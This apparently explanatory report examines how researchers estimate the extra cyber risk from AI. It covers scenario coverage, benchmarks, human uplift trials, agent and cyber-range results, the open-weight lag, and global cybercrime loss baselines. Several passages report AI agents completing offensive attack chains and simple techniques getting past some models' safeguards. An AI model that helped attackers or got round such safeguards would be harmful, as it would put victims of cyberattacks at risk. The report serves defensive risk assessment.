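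Multiplying the result for worms by the number of other attack types would not give a sound estimate of total cyber risk. Halstead and Righetti picked worms because this type of attack looked unusually dangerous, so the typical type probably adds less risk.

### Predicting where AI will help

SaferAI and Google DeepMind both favoured attacks they expected AI to make easier or more frequent. This saves effort, and leaving out an attack that AI truly doesn't affect doesn't change the marginal risk.

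But SaferAI's researchers removed scenarios in which they expected little uplift, even though uplift is part of what the risk model is supposed to estimate. The higher losses in seven of the nine modelled scenarios therefore do not mean that AI increases the harm from seven-ninths of all types of cyberattack. The results also cannot show whether the researchers were wrong about the scenarios they removed. Modelling a few of those would be a useful check.

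The realism filter has a similar weakness, because it can exclude combinations that are unrealistic without AI but among the most important to examine with it. For example, if AI gave hobbyists the ability to attack critical infrastructure, the increase in risk could be large because the baseline is close to zero.

### Searching from the hazard

Another approach is to start from the AI system and ask what harm each of its properties could enable. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, use four broad categories:

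- Capabilities, such as reasoning and planning.
- Domain knowledge, such as expertise in cybersecurity or psychology.
- Affordances, the connections, settings and surroundings that let the system act.
- Impact domains, the parts of life where harm could occur, from individuals to the biosphere.

They subdivide these categories over five tiers, down to individual hazards. For each property, assessors imagine that it reaches the highest plausible level for the system while everything else stays the same, and ask what new harm would become possible. They also consider how properties might combine, and look for harm from a system's mistakes as well as its skill. For example, an AI model might be good at making plans but bad at foreseeing their side effects.

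This search can find scenarios with no historical precedent, but it depends on what assessors can imagine. Wisakanto and colleagues say that no one can list every possible harm, and the lowest-level hazards they supply are only examples. Assessors have to add others from incident databases, specialist literature and discussions with experts, so two teams using the same categories could produce different lists.

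Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over depth, arguing that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one. In the methods paper, Murray and colleagues call this approach systematic but say that it offers a "potentially overwhelming" choice of scenarios. Both points are fair, and the two approaches could be combined by using a broad search to produce the initial list, then having analysts filter it and publish what they removed.

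The categories overlap on purpose. This helps in a search, because assessors who miss a hazard under one heading may find it under another. In a calculation of total losses, however, the overlap could cause the same loss to be counted more than once.

### Specifying the attacker

Two studies may use "novice" to describe quite different people. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a 2026 paper aimed mainly at developers who publish their models' weights, proposes describing every attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. Developers would specify these before testing a model, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial. The paper argues that specifying them early is especially urgent for open-weight models, because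 developers can't withdraw a released model if they find they tested for the wrong attacker.

A written profile makes gaps in coverage easier to see. If a developer tests whether its model helps a novice with little money and a few days, readers can see that the result does not cover a well-funded team working for a year. Separate attributes can also describe attackers who fit the OC scale poorly, such as a rich group with no technical skill.

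The greater detail makes it harder to choose which attackers to study. If each of the six attributes had three levels, there would be 729 possible profiles, even before considering different targets or types of attack. The taxonomy also leaves out motive, so it can describe what an attacker has to work with but not how likely that attacker is to strike.

### Why losses from different scenarios do not simply add up

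Murray and colleagues say that their nine risk models cannot estimate an AI model's effect on total cyber risk, which someone deciding whether to release it would want to know. They often had to narrow a scenario to make its estimate more accurate, so covering more of the risk would take many more models. Adding the results together would create further problems.

One problem is that attackers can switch targets or methods. Suppose ransomware costs small firms $60 million a year and large firms $50 million. AI then makes small firms easier to attack, and some gangs switch from large firms to small ones. Losses rise to $100 million for small firms and fall to $30 million for large ones. A model of small firms alone would show an increase of $40 million, but total losses have risen by only $20 million. For the same reason, a safeguard that prevents $40 million of losses in one scenario may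 reduce total losses by less than that if attackers move to another.

Murray and colleagues note that the ransomware group Cl0p was known for both encrypting victims' files and stealing their data, but now increasingly only steals data. A model that covers only attacks involving encryption would show a fall in risk, even if the group were making as much money as before.

An analyst who adds up losses across scenarios can also count the same loss twice. In scenario 3, a criminal steals passwords and sells them, and much of the damage occurs only when a buyer uses them in a later attack. Murray and colleagues modelled the password theft in detail and added a rougher estimate of losses from later ransomware attacks. If a separate ransomware model also included those attacks, adding the two models' losses would give too high a total. SaferAI's ransomware scenarios avoid this in principle by assuming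 a different way into the victim's network. An analyst who took ransomware losses from industry totals would have to separate the attacks by how they began. Murray and colleagues suggest linking such models so that the output of one becomes an input to the next.

Even without switching or double counting, analysts can add the scenarios' average losses but not their chances of very large losses. Suppose two scenarios each have a 5% chance of costing more than $1 billion in a year. The chance that both do so in the same year is 0.25% if they are independent, but could be as high as 5% if the release of one powerful AI model would cause both. An insurer or government preparing for a very bad year therefore needs to know how the scenarios are connected.

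### How much coverage is enough

Nobody has an objective test for whether a set of scenarios is large enough. Jackson and colleagues report this as an open problem after their 2026 workshop of 22 experts. Coverage remains partial even in cybersecurity, which has established lists of attackers and methods. Coverage is even harder to judge for risks with no historical examples, such as people losing control of an AI system.

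The workshop discussion suggested that many current methods give lower bounds on risk, but they do so only if the estimates for the included scenarios are sound. If a model omits many attacks but overestimates the risk from the rest, its total could be too low or too high. SaferAI's assumptions about access and defence may lead to such overestimates.

The SaferAI methods paper suggests a way to set limits without modelling every scenario. Analysts would judge how each modelled scenario relates to the wider category it represents, then scale down the category's limit accordingly. For example, if society would accept at most $1 billion a year in extra losses from a category of attacks, and analysts believe their scenario accounts for 10% of those losses, the scenario's limit would be $100 million a year. If its true share were only 5%, losses across the category could reach $2 billion a year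 before the scenario reached its limit. The method therefore depends on knowing the scenario's share of the risk, which is the hardest thing to establish.

Adding scenarios also leaves less time to make each one detailed. Modelling all 560 combinations one after another, at up to a month each, could take SaferAI's experts more than 46 years. Workshop participants saw value in combining several weak sources of evidence to find at least the order of magnitude of a risk. Analysts could make such rough estimates for many scenarios and build detailed models only for those that look most serious.

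Coverage can also shrink over time as attackers and defenders respond to each other. Jackson and colleagues warn that one representative attack may not adequately describe even a single year. Modellers could build these responses into their models, but that would require many more uncertain estimates. They could instead replace the scenarios often, though workshop participants feared that the field lacks the resources to keep up. Sharing parts between scenarios would reduce the work. Cyber modellers can already reuse the stages in the ATT&CK catalogue, but Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for chemical or biological misuse.

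The workshop participants also favoured using several models with different assumptions, because agreement between the results would give more confidence in them. This would help most with errors in how people model a given scenario. If every model leaves out the same kind of attack, the results can agree without accounting for it.

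## How much AI helps cyber attackers

For each scenario, analysts have to estimate how much AI changes the risk factors. Researchers look for this uplift in test scores, experiments with people, the cost of attacks and real incidents. Each kind of evidence leaves a different part of the estimate to judgement.

| Evidence | What researchers observe | What they still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Which separate tasks an AI model can solve | How solving them would affect a real attack |
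| Cyber range, a simulated network | Whether an AI model can complete a whole attack | How real networks and active defenders would change the result |
| Human uplift trial | How much better people do with AI than without it | Whether the participants resemble attackers, and how many people would attack |
| Cost of difficult steps | How much time or money AI saves | How many more attacks the saving would lead to |
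| Records of real attacks | What attackers did and, sometimes, which tools they used | What they would have done without AI |

### How SaferAI chose and ranked its benchmarks

Murray and colleagues considered about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks before choosing Cybench and BountyBench as their key risk indicators. They wanted tests that AI models had not yet mastered, that other researchers trusted and that resembled real attacks. They also wanted fixed scoring, so a given score would always represent the same level of ability, and tasks they could rank by difficulty. Most candidates failed to meet these criteria because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on a language model to mark the answers.

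Cybench consists of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, in which contestants break into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. BountyBench tests whether AI models can find, exploit or fix real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards.

For Cybench, Murray and colleagues measured a task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. This measure is noisy, because a task can take a long time without being hard and the fastest team is not typical. BountyBench has no record of human solve times, and the size of a task's reward was a poor guide to its difficulty. The researchers therefore had a language model rank the tasks in four ways: by scoring each task's difficulty, by estimating how long a person would need, by repeatedly picking the easiest task left, and by repeatedly picking the hardest. They combined the four lists with a Borda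 count, a voting method that gives each task points for its position on each list. A cybersecurity expert then independently ranked some of the tasks as a check.

The order matters because each estimate is for an AI model that can solve every task up to a given difficulty, so a model that can also solve a harder task should never pose less risk. Yet the AI system that produced most of SaferAI's estimates sometimes predicted less uplift for a harder task than for an easier one. Murray and colleagues suggest that the system may have given too much weight to how closely each task resembled the stage of the attack, or that its estimates may have reflected difficulty more accurately than their ranking. The human experts' estimates of total risk rose steadily with difficulty, but they saw all the tasks together, which may have led them to give higher estimates for harder tasks.

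### Where the tasks do not match the attack

Murray and colleagues generally used Cybench for risk factors that involve cryptography or creative tool use. They used BountyBench for factors that involve exploiting software or the features of working business systems. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, the manipulation of people, so they assumed that general hacking ability gives some indication of skill at it.

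That assumption is weakest for phishing by amateurs, which relies mostly on persuasion. Phishing also had the largest proportional increase of the nine scenarios, so one of SaferAI's most striking results comes from the scenario its benchmarks fit worst. If a new AI model were much more persuasive but no better at hacking, its benchmark scores, and therefore the estimated risk, would stay the same.

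SaferAI first tried the approach on a smaller scale. In a pilot study, Murray and colleagues asked experts to translate Cybench results into estimates of a single risk factor. They used the IDEA protocol, as they later did for ransomware. Because it covered only one factor, the pilot could not establish how much total losses would rise.

### The RAND trial

A benchmark score is also weak evidence of what a person could do with the AI model's help. To find out, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) commissioned a randomised controlled trial from RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and had 157 participants, about half of whom could use AI tools.

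The participants were novices or people with technical backgrounds, a few of whom knew some cybersecurity. They attempted three attack chains, each a sequence of questions that leads to a complete attack on a test system. The challenges covered network operations, breaking into an operating system, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The AI models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

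| Effect of AI access | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Share completing the easiest chain | 18 percentage points higher | 5 percentage points higher |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| Completion of the harder chains | Almost nobody, with or without AI | Almost nobody, with or without AI |

Aguirre and colleagues report that the estimates for completing a chain were generally not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain differences of that size. The differences in speed were also not significant. Overall, the researchers found limited evidence that AI gives uplift for a whole attack or that novices benefit more.

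AI may have helped even if a trial finds no statistically significant difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 novices had AI, 40 did not, and about half of the 80 completed the attack chain. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 22 percentage points, so an observed increase of 18 points would be compatible with anything from a small decrease to an increase of 40 points. A trial of this size can rule out an enormous effect on the easiest chain, but not a smaller effect that would still matter.

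To use the 18-point rise, a modeller would also need the starting rate, because SaferAI's efficacy uplift is a ratio. A rise from 10% to 28% multiplies the rate by 2.8, but a rise from 50% to 68% multiplies it by only 1.36.

The speed results cover only people who finished, so they may understate how much time AI saves. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start, but those who finish without AI may be more skilled on average than those who finish with it.

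AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, in which AI gives people some basic skills and the motivation to continue but doesn't make every later step easier. In a risk model, this effect might mainly increase the number of actors. It would increase the probability of success less, because an attacker who gets through the early stages more often can still fail at the later ones.

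Safeguards also affected the results. Half of the participants with AI got at least one refusal, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured AI with its safeguards on, whereas SaferAI assumes in its models that attackers face no safeguards.

Two other datasets suggest that AI helps less skilled people to some extent. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, 38 novices made 101 attempts at simple tasks divided into steps. Those with code from an AI model got nearly one step further on average. Counting steps can reveal help that would be missed by counting only completed attacks, but an extra step does no damage if the attack still fails.

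The second dataset comes from a 72-hour hacking competition. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that about 73% of 120 teams using AI agents (systems that can carry out a series of actions on their own) completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. The advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. But the teams chose whether to use AI, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the people who entered.

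### From chatbots to agents

RAND's trial, published in May 2026, was soon out of date. A month later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026) reported the results of giving the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Using AI models available in April 2026, the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The trial's participants had up to eight hours.

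The researchers used simple instructions with no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge and intervened only when a process stalled. They conclude that anyone able to install the software could now complete attacks that novices and technical users had failed to complete with 2025 chatbots. The study tested agents and was not a second human trial, so it doesn't show how many novices would succeed in practice. In one case, an AI model used progress that a different model had already made, which saved time and money.

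Even so, those details can't explain such a large change. People had almost no success on the harder challenges, with or without AI, while the agent succeeded at all of them. A modeller who used the trial to set AI's effect on difficult attacks at zero would have been badly wrong within months.

The test systems had no defenders who could notice an attack and respond. Sperisen and colleagues point out that AI may also be helping defenders, which tests of attack alone can't measure. They argue that researchers now need tests with active defenders, though these are much more expensive to build and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

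### Measuring the cost of bottlenecks

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind focus instead on the resources an attack requires, which they asked experts to estimate for each step. According to Murray and colleagues, the DeepMind team treats a step as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the total, then measures how much AI reduces the resources needed for that step. The team created 50 challenges covering different phases of an attack to measure this.

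Suppose a hypothetical attack costs $100,000: $60,000 for one step, $30,000 for another and $1,000 for each of ten small steps. If AI halves the cost of the largest step, the total falls to $70,000, whereas making all ten small steps free only lowers it to $90,000. An AI model could therefore do well on many minor tasks without making the attack much cheaper.

Bottlenecks also change as AI improves. If AI made both expensive steps free, the attack would cost $10,000, and each of the ten remaining steps would account for 10% of that. All ten would then count as bottlenecks, although none did before.

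Measuring how much work an attack takes can reveal changes that a success rate would not show. An AI model that cut a week's work to a day might not make an attack more likely to succeed, but it would let a gang attempt more attacks.

However, a cost saving does not determine how many more attacks occur. A gang that spends half as much on each attack might attack twice as often, choose harder targets or keep the money. The approach also works poorly when an attacker can't complete a step however much they spend, because there is no existing cost to reduce. Murray and colleagues prefer to estimate the probability of success at each step. They argue that this can also identify bottlenecks and may be easier to apply to other kinds of risk.

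### AI's cyber capability in late 2026

The AI models in most of these studies are far behind today's. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

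Most of that evidence concerns exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI was less sure how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. In May 2026, after Anthropic had given selected defenders access to the model, reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 level. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so more searching may explain much of the increase. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, found only one minor flaw with the model's help, along with four false alarms. Applying one overall measure of AI progress to every stage of an attack may therefore be misleading.

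Mythos Preview also came close to the maximum score on Cybench. In its estimates for October 2025, SaferAI had assumed that the best AI could solve 55% of the tasks. SaferAI requires benchmarks that AI models have not yet mastered, and Cybench no longer qualifies. The risk-model factors linked to Cybench are at or near their highest level, so further progress in AI would barely change them. The factors linked to BountyBench need a separate update, because a high score on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a high score on the other.

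In June, the models' scores still differed on harder tests. On CyScenarioBench, which requires complete attacks, Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 16.6%, according to results that Epoch AI collected.

AISI has also had to keep building harder tests. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. By December, two OpenAI models had successfully attacked a much better protected test network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, without human help or a route planted by AISI. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

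The attacks were also cheap, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Running the AI model would be a minor expense even for an individual professional hacker, who has a budget of up to $10,000 on the OC scale.

The Zero Energy result needs several qualifications before use in a risk model. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security team, and AISI had to turn off one set of protections for technical reasons. A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small and lacked the cloud services that most organisations use. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, though it noted that human guidance or a larger budget could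 improve the results.

These results overtake several inputs that modellers might otherwise use:

| Older input | What it suggested | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's level for the best AI of October 2025 | AI could solve 55% of Cybench | Mythos Preview came close to the maximum by June 2026 |
| RAND's human trial | Almost nobody could complete the harder challenges, even with AI | An AI agent solved all of them, in under an hour each |
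| AISI's November 2025 estimate of progress | The length of cyber tasks AI can complete doubles every 8 months | AISI revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026, and newer models then beat that trend |

The last row comes from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need to complete it.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the Zero Energy result on the day AISI published it. Its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, argues that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, by the IT support company fromIT, NCSC considers a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. By that standard, the AI inputs to SaferAI's models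 would probably be out of date, though not the models' structure.

### What attackers have done with AI

So far, there is less evidence from real attacks than from tests that AI helps attackers. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, by the journalist Martin (2026), reports that in September 2026, five months after Mythos Preview appeared, software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that in early November the NCSC warned of a coming surge, but experts had not yet seen attackers exploit flaws more often.

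Three weeks later, however, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in these attacks since September, with incidents across several sectors. Attackers were using agent software originally built for authorised security testing. One such tool was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission.

The NCSC stressed that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The speed, scale, persistence and cost of the attacks had changed. This fits volume uplift better than an increase in attackers' capabilities. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

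The reports do not provide a multiplier for a risk model. A rise in AI-assisted attacks is not necessarily a rise in all attacks, because some criminals may have switched tools. That could be why the NCSC saw more AI-assisted attacks in a period when officials saw no general rise in exploitation. Investigators may also have become better at recognising AI's involvement. To estimate uplift, a modeller would need to know how many attacks took place in total, how many succeeded and how many would have happened without AI.

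The gap between tests and incidents has several possible explanations. Criminals may take time to adopt new tools, defenders may have used AI to fix many of the flaws first, or attackers may not have had access to the most capable models.

### How soon attackers get access

SaferAI assumes in its risk models that attackers can use all of an AI model's dangerous abilities, either by getting around the safeguards or by running a modified open-weight model. The assumption is reasonable for open-weight models, but whether it is reasonable for the newest closed models depends on how well the developer's safeguards work.

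One way to judge the assumption is to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry compared the two using Epoch AI's cyber index. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests and models, so the October figure does not show that the gap has widened again. AISI found a gap of about four months for GLM-5.3's predecessor on short tasks, but nearly seven months on a long simulated attack. The long test is closer to what an attacker has to do, though AISI considers it weaker evidence because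 it has fewer tests of that kind.

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of six and a half months means that the best closed models can handle tasks about 2.6 times as long as the best open models can. At the older rate of one doubling every eight months, the ratio would be only about 1.8.

Risk models can therefore reasonably assume unrestricted access to AI that is more than about six months old. SaferAI's risk models would probably overestimate how much harm a new, well-guarded closed model could do in its first months, but this problem would not arise with a new open-weight model.

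Attackers can also use closed models before open ones catch up. They can try to get around a model's refusals through prompting, as many of RAND's participants had to, and the NCSC says that some buy access from illegal resellers. Safeguards differ greatly between developers. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. Safeguards that stop simple techniques also may not stop a determined group.

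The delay gives defenders time to prepare. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. SaferAI's models leave out this benefit. How much it reduces risk depends on how many of the flaws companies fixed, and how many of their customers installed the fixes, before GLM-5.3 arrived.

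Once an open-weight model catches up with a closed model, it can cost less to use. AISI estimated that a long test run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the older Claude models that performed similarly. Lee's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, a study for Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 could produce working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser at roughly $1,000 each. An individual professional hacker could afford several, but would still have to reach victims and find a way to profit.

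## Baseline losses and the cost of an attack

Uplift is a ratio, so an analyst needs a baseline to turn it into dollars. GovAI estimates that cybercrime now costs between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. If AI raises annual losses by 20%, the added loss is $20 billion at the low end of that range and $200 billion at the high end, so even a perfect measurement of uplift would leave the added loss uncertain by a factor of ten. If the uplift could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, the added loss could be anywhere from $5 billion to $500 billion.

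The baseline matters less for comparing safeguards than for judging whether the added loss exceeds a fixed dollar limit.

### What counts as a loss

*Global Cybercrime Damages*, a GovAI report (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), reviews 27 estimates of annual damage. It takes seven directly from their sources and derives the other 20 from surveys, crime reports, cryptocurrency payments and similar data. Earlier published figures ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars.

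Some of the spread comes from differences in what people count. Lukosiute and colleagues include attacks on computers and data, and also fraud that relies on technology. They include fraud partly because criminals often steal personal data from a company in order to defraud individuals, who then bear much of the cost of the breach. They sort the costs into four types:

| Type of cost | Examples | In GovAI's total? |
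|---|---|---|
| Direct losses | Money stolen, lost to fraud or paid as ransom | Yes |
| Response costs | Outside investigators, replacement equipment, legal fees | Yes |
| Defence spending | Staff and products that prevent attacks | Yes |
| Wider disruption | Lost business, interrupted public services, stolen trade secrets, loss of trust | No |

Wider disruption was left out because estimates of it depend more on subjective judgement, but it can be the largest part of the damage from an attack, as it apparently was for the NotPetya worm.

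Double counting arises when figures for different types of cost overlap. Suppose a firm pays a $1 million ransom and spends $2 million on recovery. If an analyst takes the ransom from payment records and the response costs from a survey in which the firm included the ransom, the total will be $4 million instead of $3 million. Lukosiute and colleagues list ransoms under both direct losses and response costs. This shouldn't inflate their total, because they take both types of business cost from a single survey figure.

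Security spending creates a larger overlap. Market researchers put it at between $155 billion and $244 billion in 2024, but those figures include what victims spend responding to attacks. Lukosiute and colleagues took a midpoint of about $200 billion and counted half of it as defence, because they did not know the true split. If defence's true share were 80%, their total would rise by $60 billion.

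### Estimates that miss their target

Estimates of baseline losses often start from crime reports. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI's complaint centre in 2024. If they report only one crime in ten, and losses in other countries are proportional to the size of their economies, the global figure is about $630 billion. If they report nine in ten, it is about $70 billion. The usual adjustment for unreported crimes assumes that they cost as much as reported ones, although people may be more likely to report large losses. Lukosiute and colleagues have low to moderate confidence in this method, which covers only direct losses.

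Three economic models that RAND published in 2018 warrant very low confidence as measures of actual losses. They gave total costs of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The first two leave out the probability of an attack, so they estimate what businesses could lose, not what they do lose. The second also treats every asset as exposed, even a cornfield. The third takes the losses from about 900 unusually severe recorded incidents and applies them to whole sectors of the economy. Its total would be about 22% of the world's GDP. RAND did not set out to measure actual losses, so the fault lies mainly with people who cite the figures that way.

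Security companies may also publish high estimates to attract publicity. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that estimates can also be too low when they assume that cybercrime can't cost more than car crashes or petty theft. Unlike a burglar, a hacker doesn't have to be physically present. This is a good reason to reject the assumed limit, though it doesn't support any particular higher figure.

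### How GovAI reached $500 billion

Lukosiute and colleagues prefer surveys that ask a large random sample of people or firms about their losses, because these also capture crimes that nobody reported. For businesses, they used a 2025 British government survey of 2,180 firms. In the previous year, 43% had experienced a breach or attack, and 16% of those had suffered some harm. The worst incident cost the harmed firms £8,260 on average. Spread across all firms, that is about $726 each, which they scaled up to the world:

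**$726 × 3 × 1.43 million firms × 1.8 × 32 ≈ $180 billion**

The factor of 3 is a guess at the ratio of a firm's total losses to the loss from its worst incident. The 1.8 adds the public sector, and the 32 scales from the British economy to the world's. Lukosiute and colleagues round the result to $200 billion. It would be $60 billion if the worst incident were a firm's only loss, and $1.2 trillion if each of roughly 20 attacks a year were equally costly. The researchers think the truth is closer to the lower end.

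The estimate of individuals' losses is based on a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults, who had lost an average of $49 a year to six types of cybercrime. Adjusting for inflation, other types of cybercrime and the size of the world economy brings the estimate to about $200 billion. However, the six types make up 14% of cybercrime in the list of assumptions but 30% in the formula. With 14%, individuals' losses would be about $440 billion, and the total for all cybercrime would be over $700 billion.

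The source report's central estimate is $500 billion a year, including $100 billion for defence, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The report also gives a range of $200 billion to $550 billion, which looks too narrow given how much depends on a few guesses. The wider interval is safer to use.

At the central estimate, a 20% increase in damage would add $100 billion a year, assuming defence spending grows at the same rate as the other costs. If AI increased only the $400 billion of direct losses and response costs, they would have to rise by 25% to add the same amount. An increase of $1 billion would be 0.2% of the total, far too small to detect in data this poor.

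### Baselines with and without AI

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI measure marginal risk against a world with little or no AI use by attackers, while Halstead and Righetti at GovAI measure it against one in which AI stops improving. Suppose a type of crime would cost $50 billion a year without AI, costs $60 billion with today's AI and would cost $80 billion with a future model. The future model's marginal risk is $30 billion a year by SaferAI's definition and $20 billion by GovAI's.

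SaferAI's baseline suits a government that wants to know how much harm AI causes in total. GovAI's baseline is closer to what a developer needs when deciding whether to release its next model. The $500 billion estimate matches neither baseline exactly, because its figures for individuals come from 2020, before criminals had capable chatbots, while its business figures include whatever AI contributed to attacks in the year before the 2025 survey.

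A baseline without AI becomes harder to observe every year, as fewer attackers work without it. Analysts can use older data, but crime has also changed for other reasons. The six crimes in the American survey fell from 30% of relevant complaints in 2019 to 14% in 2024, as other crimes, such as cryptocurrency investment fraud, grew. Attributing all the growth since 2020 to AI would overstate uplift. Defenders have adopted AI too, so a baseline without AI would also have to exclude its benefits to them.

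Halstead and Righetti's baseline was easier to observe when they ran their survey, because it described the AI of the time. AI has since improved, so a world with only 2025 AI is now hypothetical too.

A survey that used the same method each year might measure the trend in losses more reliably than their level, since some of its errors would stay the same. It still couldn't separate AI's contribution from other causes. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest tracking more specific signs for each type of crime, such as AI-generated code in malicious software or changes in how scam operations employ people.

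### The damage from WannaCry and NotPetya

The damage per successful attack is easier to study than the global total, but data are poor even for the most famous attacks. Halstead and Righetti found only one academic study that estimated the cost of the NotPetya worm and explained its method. Crosignani and colleagues (2023) identified eight affected companies outside Ukraine, which together reported losses of $1.8 billion. They compared those companies' customers with similar firms that had no affected supplier. The customers' profits were about $7.3 billion lower than expected, which brought the total to $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars.

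This figure could be too high, because competitors may have gained some of the lost business and some sales were only delayed. It could also be too low, because it leaves out governments and every company in Ukraine, where about 75% of infections occurred. Halstead and Righetti also started from the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that NotPetya cost 0.5% of the country's GDP. They worked out a cost per infection, adjusted it for incomes in other countries and got only $2.6 billion. They trust this estimate less, and the head of Ukraine's cyber police described such figures at the time as "rather arbitrary calculations". They put NotPetya's total cost at $3 billion to $10 billion and use about $10 billion as their main estimate.

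They found no rigorous estimate of WannaCry's cost, so they made two rough ones. WannaCry infected about 230,000 computers and probably did less damage to each than NotPetya, which they estimated cost $17,000 per infection. Multiplying that figure by the number of WannaCry infections gives an upper limit of about $4 billion. For their main estimate, they scaled up an estimated £6 million in costs to English hospitals, which gave about $1 billion worldwide. A separate government estimate of the cost to England's health service was £92 million, roughly 15 times as much. The global figure is only a rough guide, since estimates for even one well-studied victim differ that much.

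Older estimates are less reliable. A widely used dataset puts the damage from two worms of the early 2000s, SoBig and MyDoom, at $65 billion and $67 billion. Halstead and Righetti found no published calculations behind any of the dataset's figures. Figures for SoBig given at a single congressional hearing in 2003 ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Where sources disagreed, the dataset's compiler chose the higher figure because he wanted to show that even high estimates put cyber risk below what many people claimed. Forecasts based on the dataset's figures will probably overestimate future damage.

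Many of the largest damage estimates came from Mi2g, a security firm that kept its method secret and had a financial interest in publicity. Its data implied that damage from major attacks rose 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while a survey of American organisations showed a 1.6-fold rise. Applying the survey's trend to Mi2g's 1999 figure gives $4 billion for 2003, compared with Mi2g's $120 billion. Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if pre-2005 estimates were at least ten times too high.

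### Why rare large losses dominate an average

Halstead and Righetti's worst-case estimates for the two 2017 worms show how large a rare loss could be. They first calculated that if WannaCry had kept spreading at its early rate, six more hours would have brought the damage to $66 billion, and 12 more hours to $2.2 trillion. They consider the larger figures unrealistic because defenders would have disconnected machines, and because a company that has already shut down loses little more when the worm reaches its remaining computers.

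Halstead and Righetti compared this estimate with those from other methods. If NotPetya had cost every country 0.5% of its GDP, as the minister claimed it had cost Ukraine, the total would have been $408 billion. They put the cost of replacing 5% of the world's computers, the share one official said NotPetya had destroyed in Ukraine, at $25 billion, although their inputs of 100 million computers at $500 each come to $50 billion. In 2019, the insurance market Lloyd's published scenarios in which a similar worm would cost $85 billion to $193 billion. Halstead and Righetti settled on worst cases of around $100 billion, and think better security has made damage on that scale harder to achieve today.

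WannaCry and NotPetya together cost about $11 billion, 91% of it from NotPetya. Averaged over 2009 to 2025, that is $0.65 billion a year. One additional $100 billion worm in the same period would have raised the average to $6.5 billion a year.

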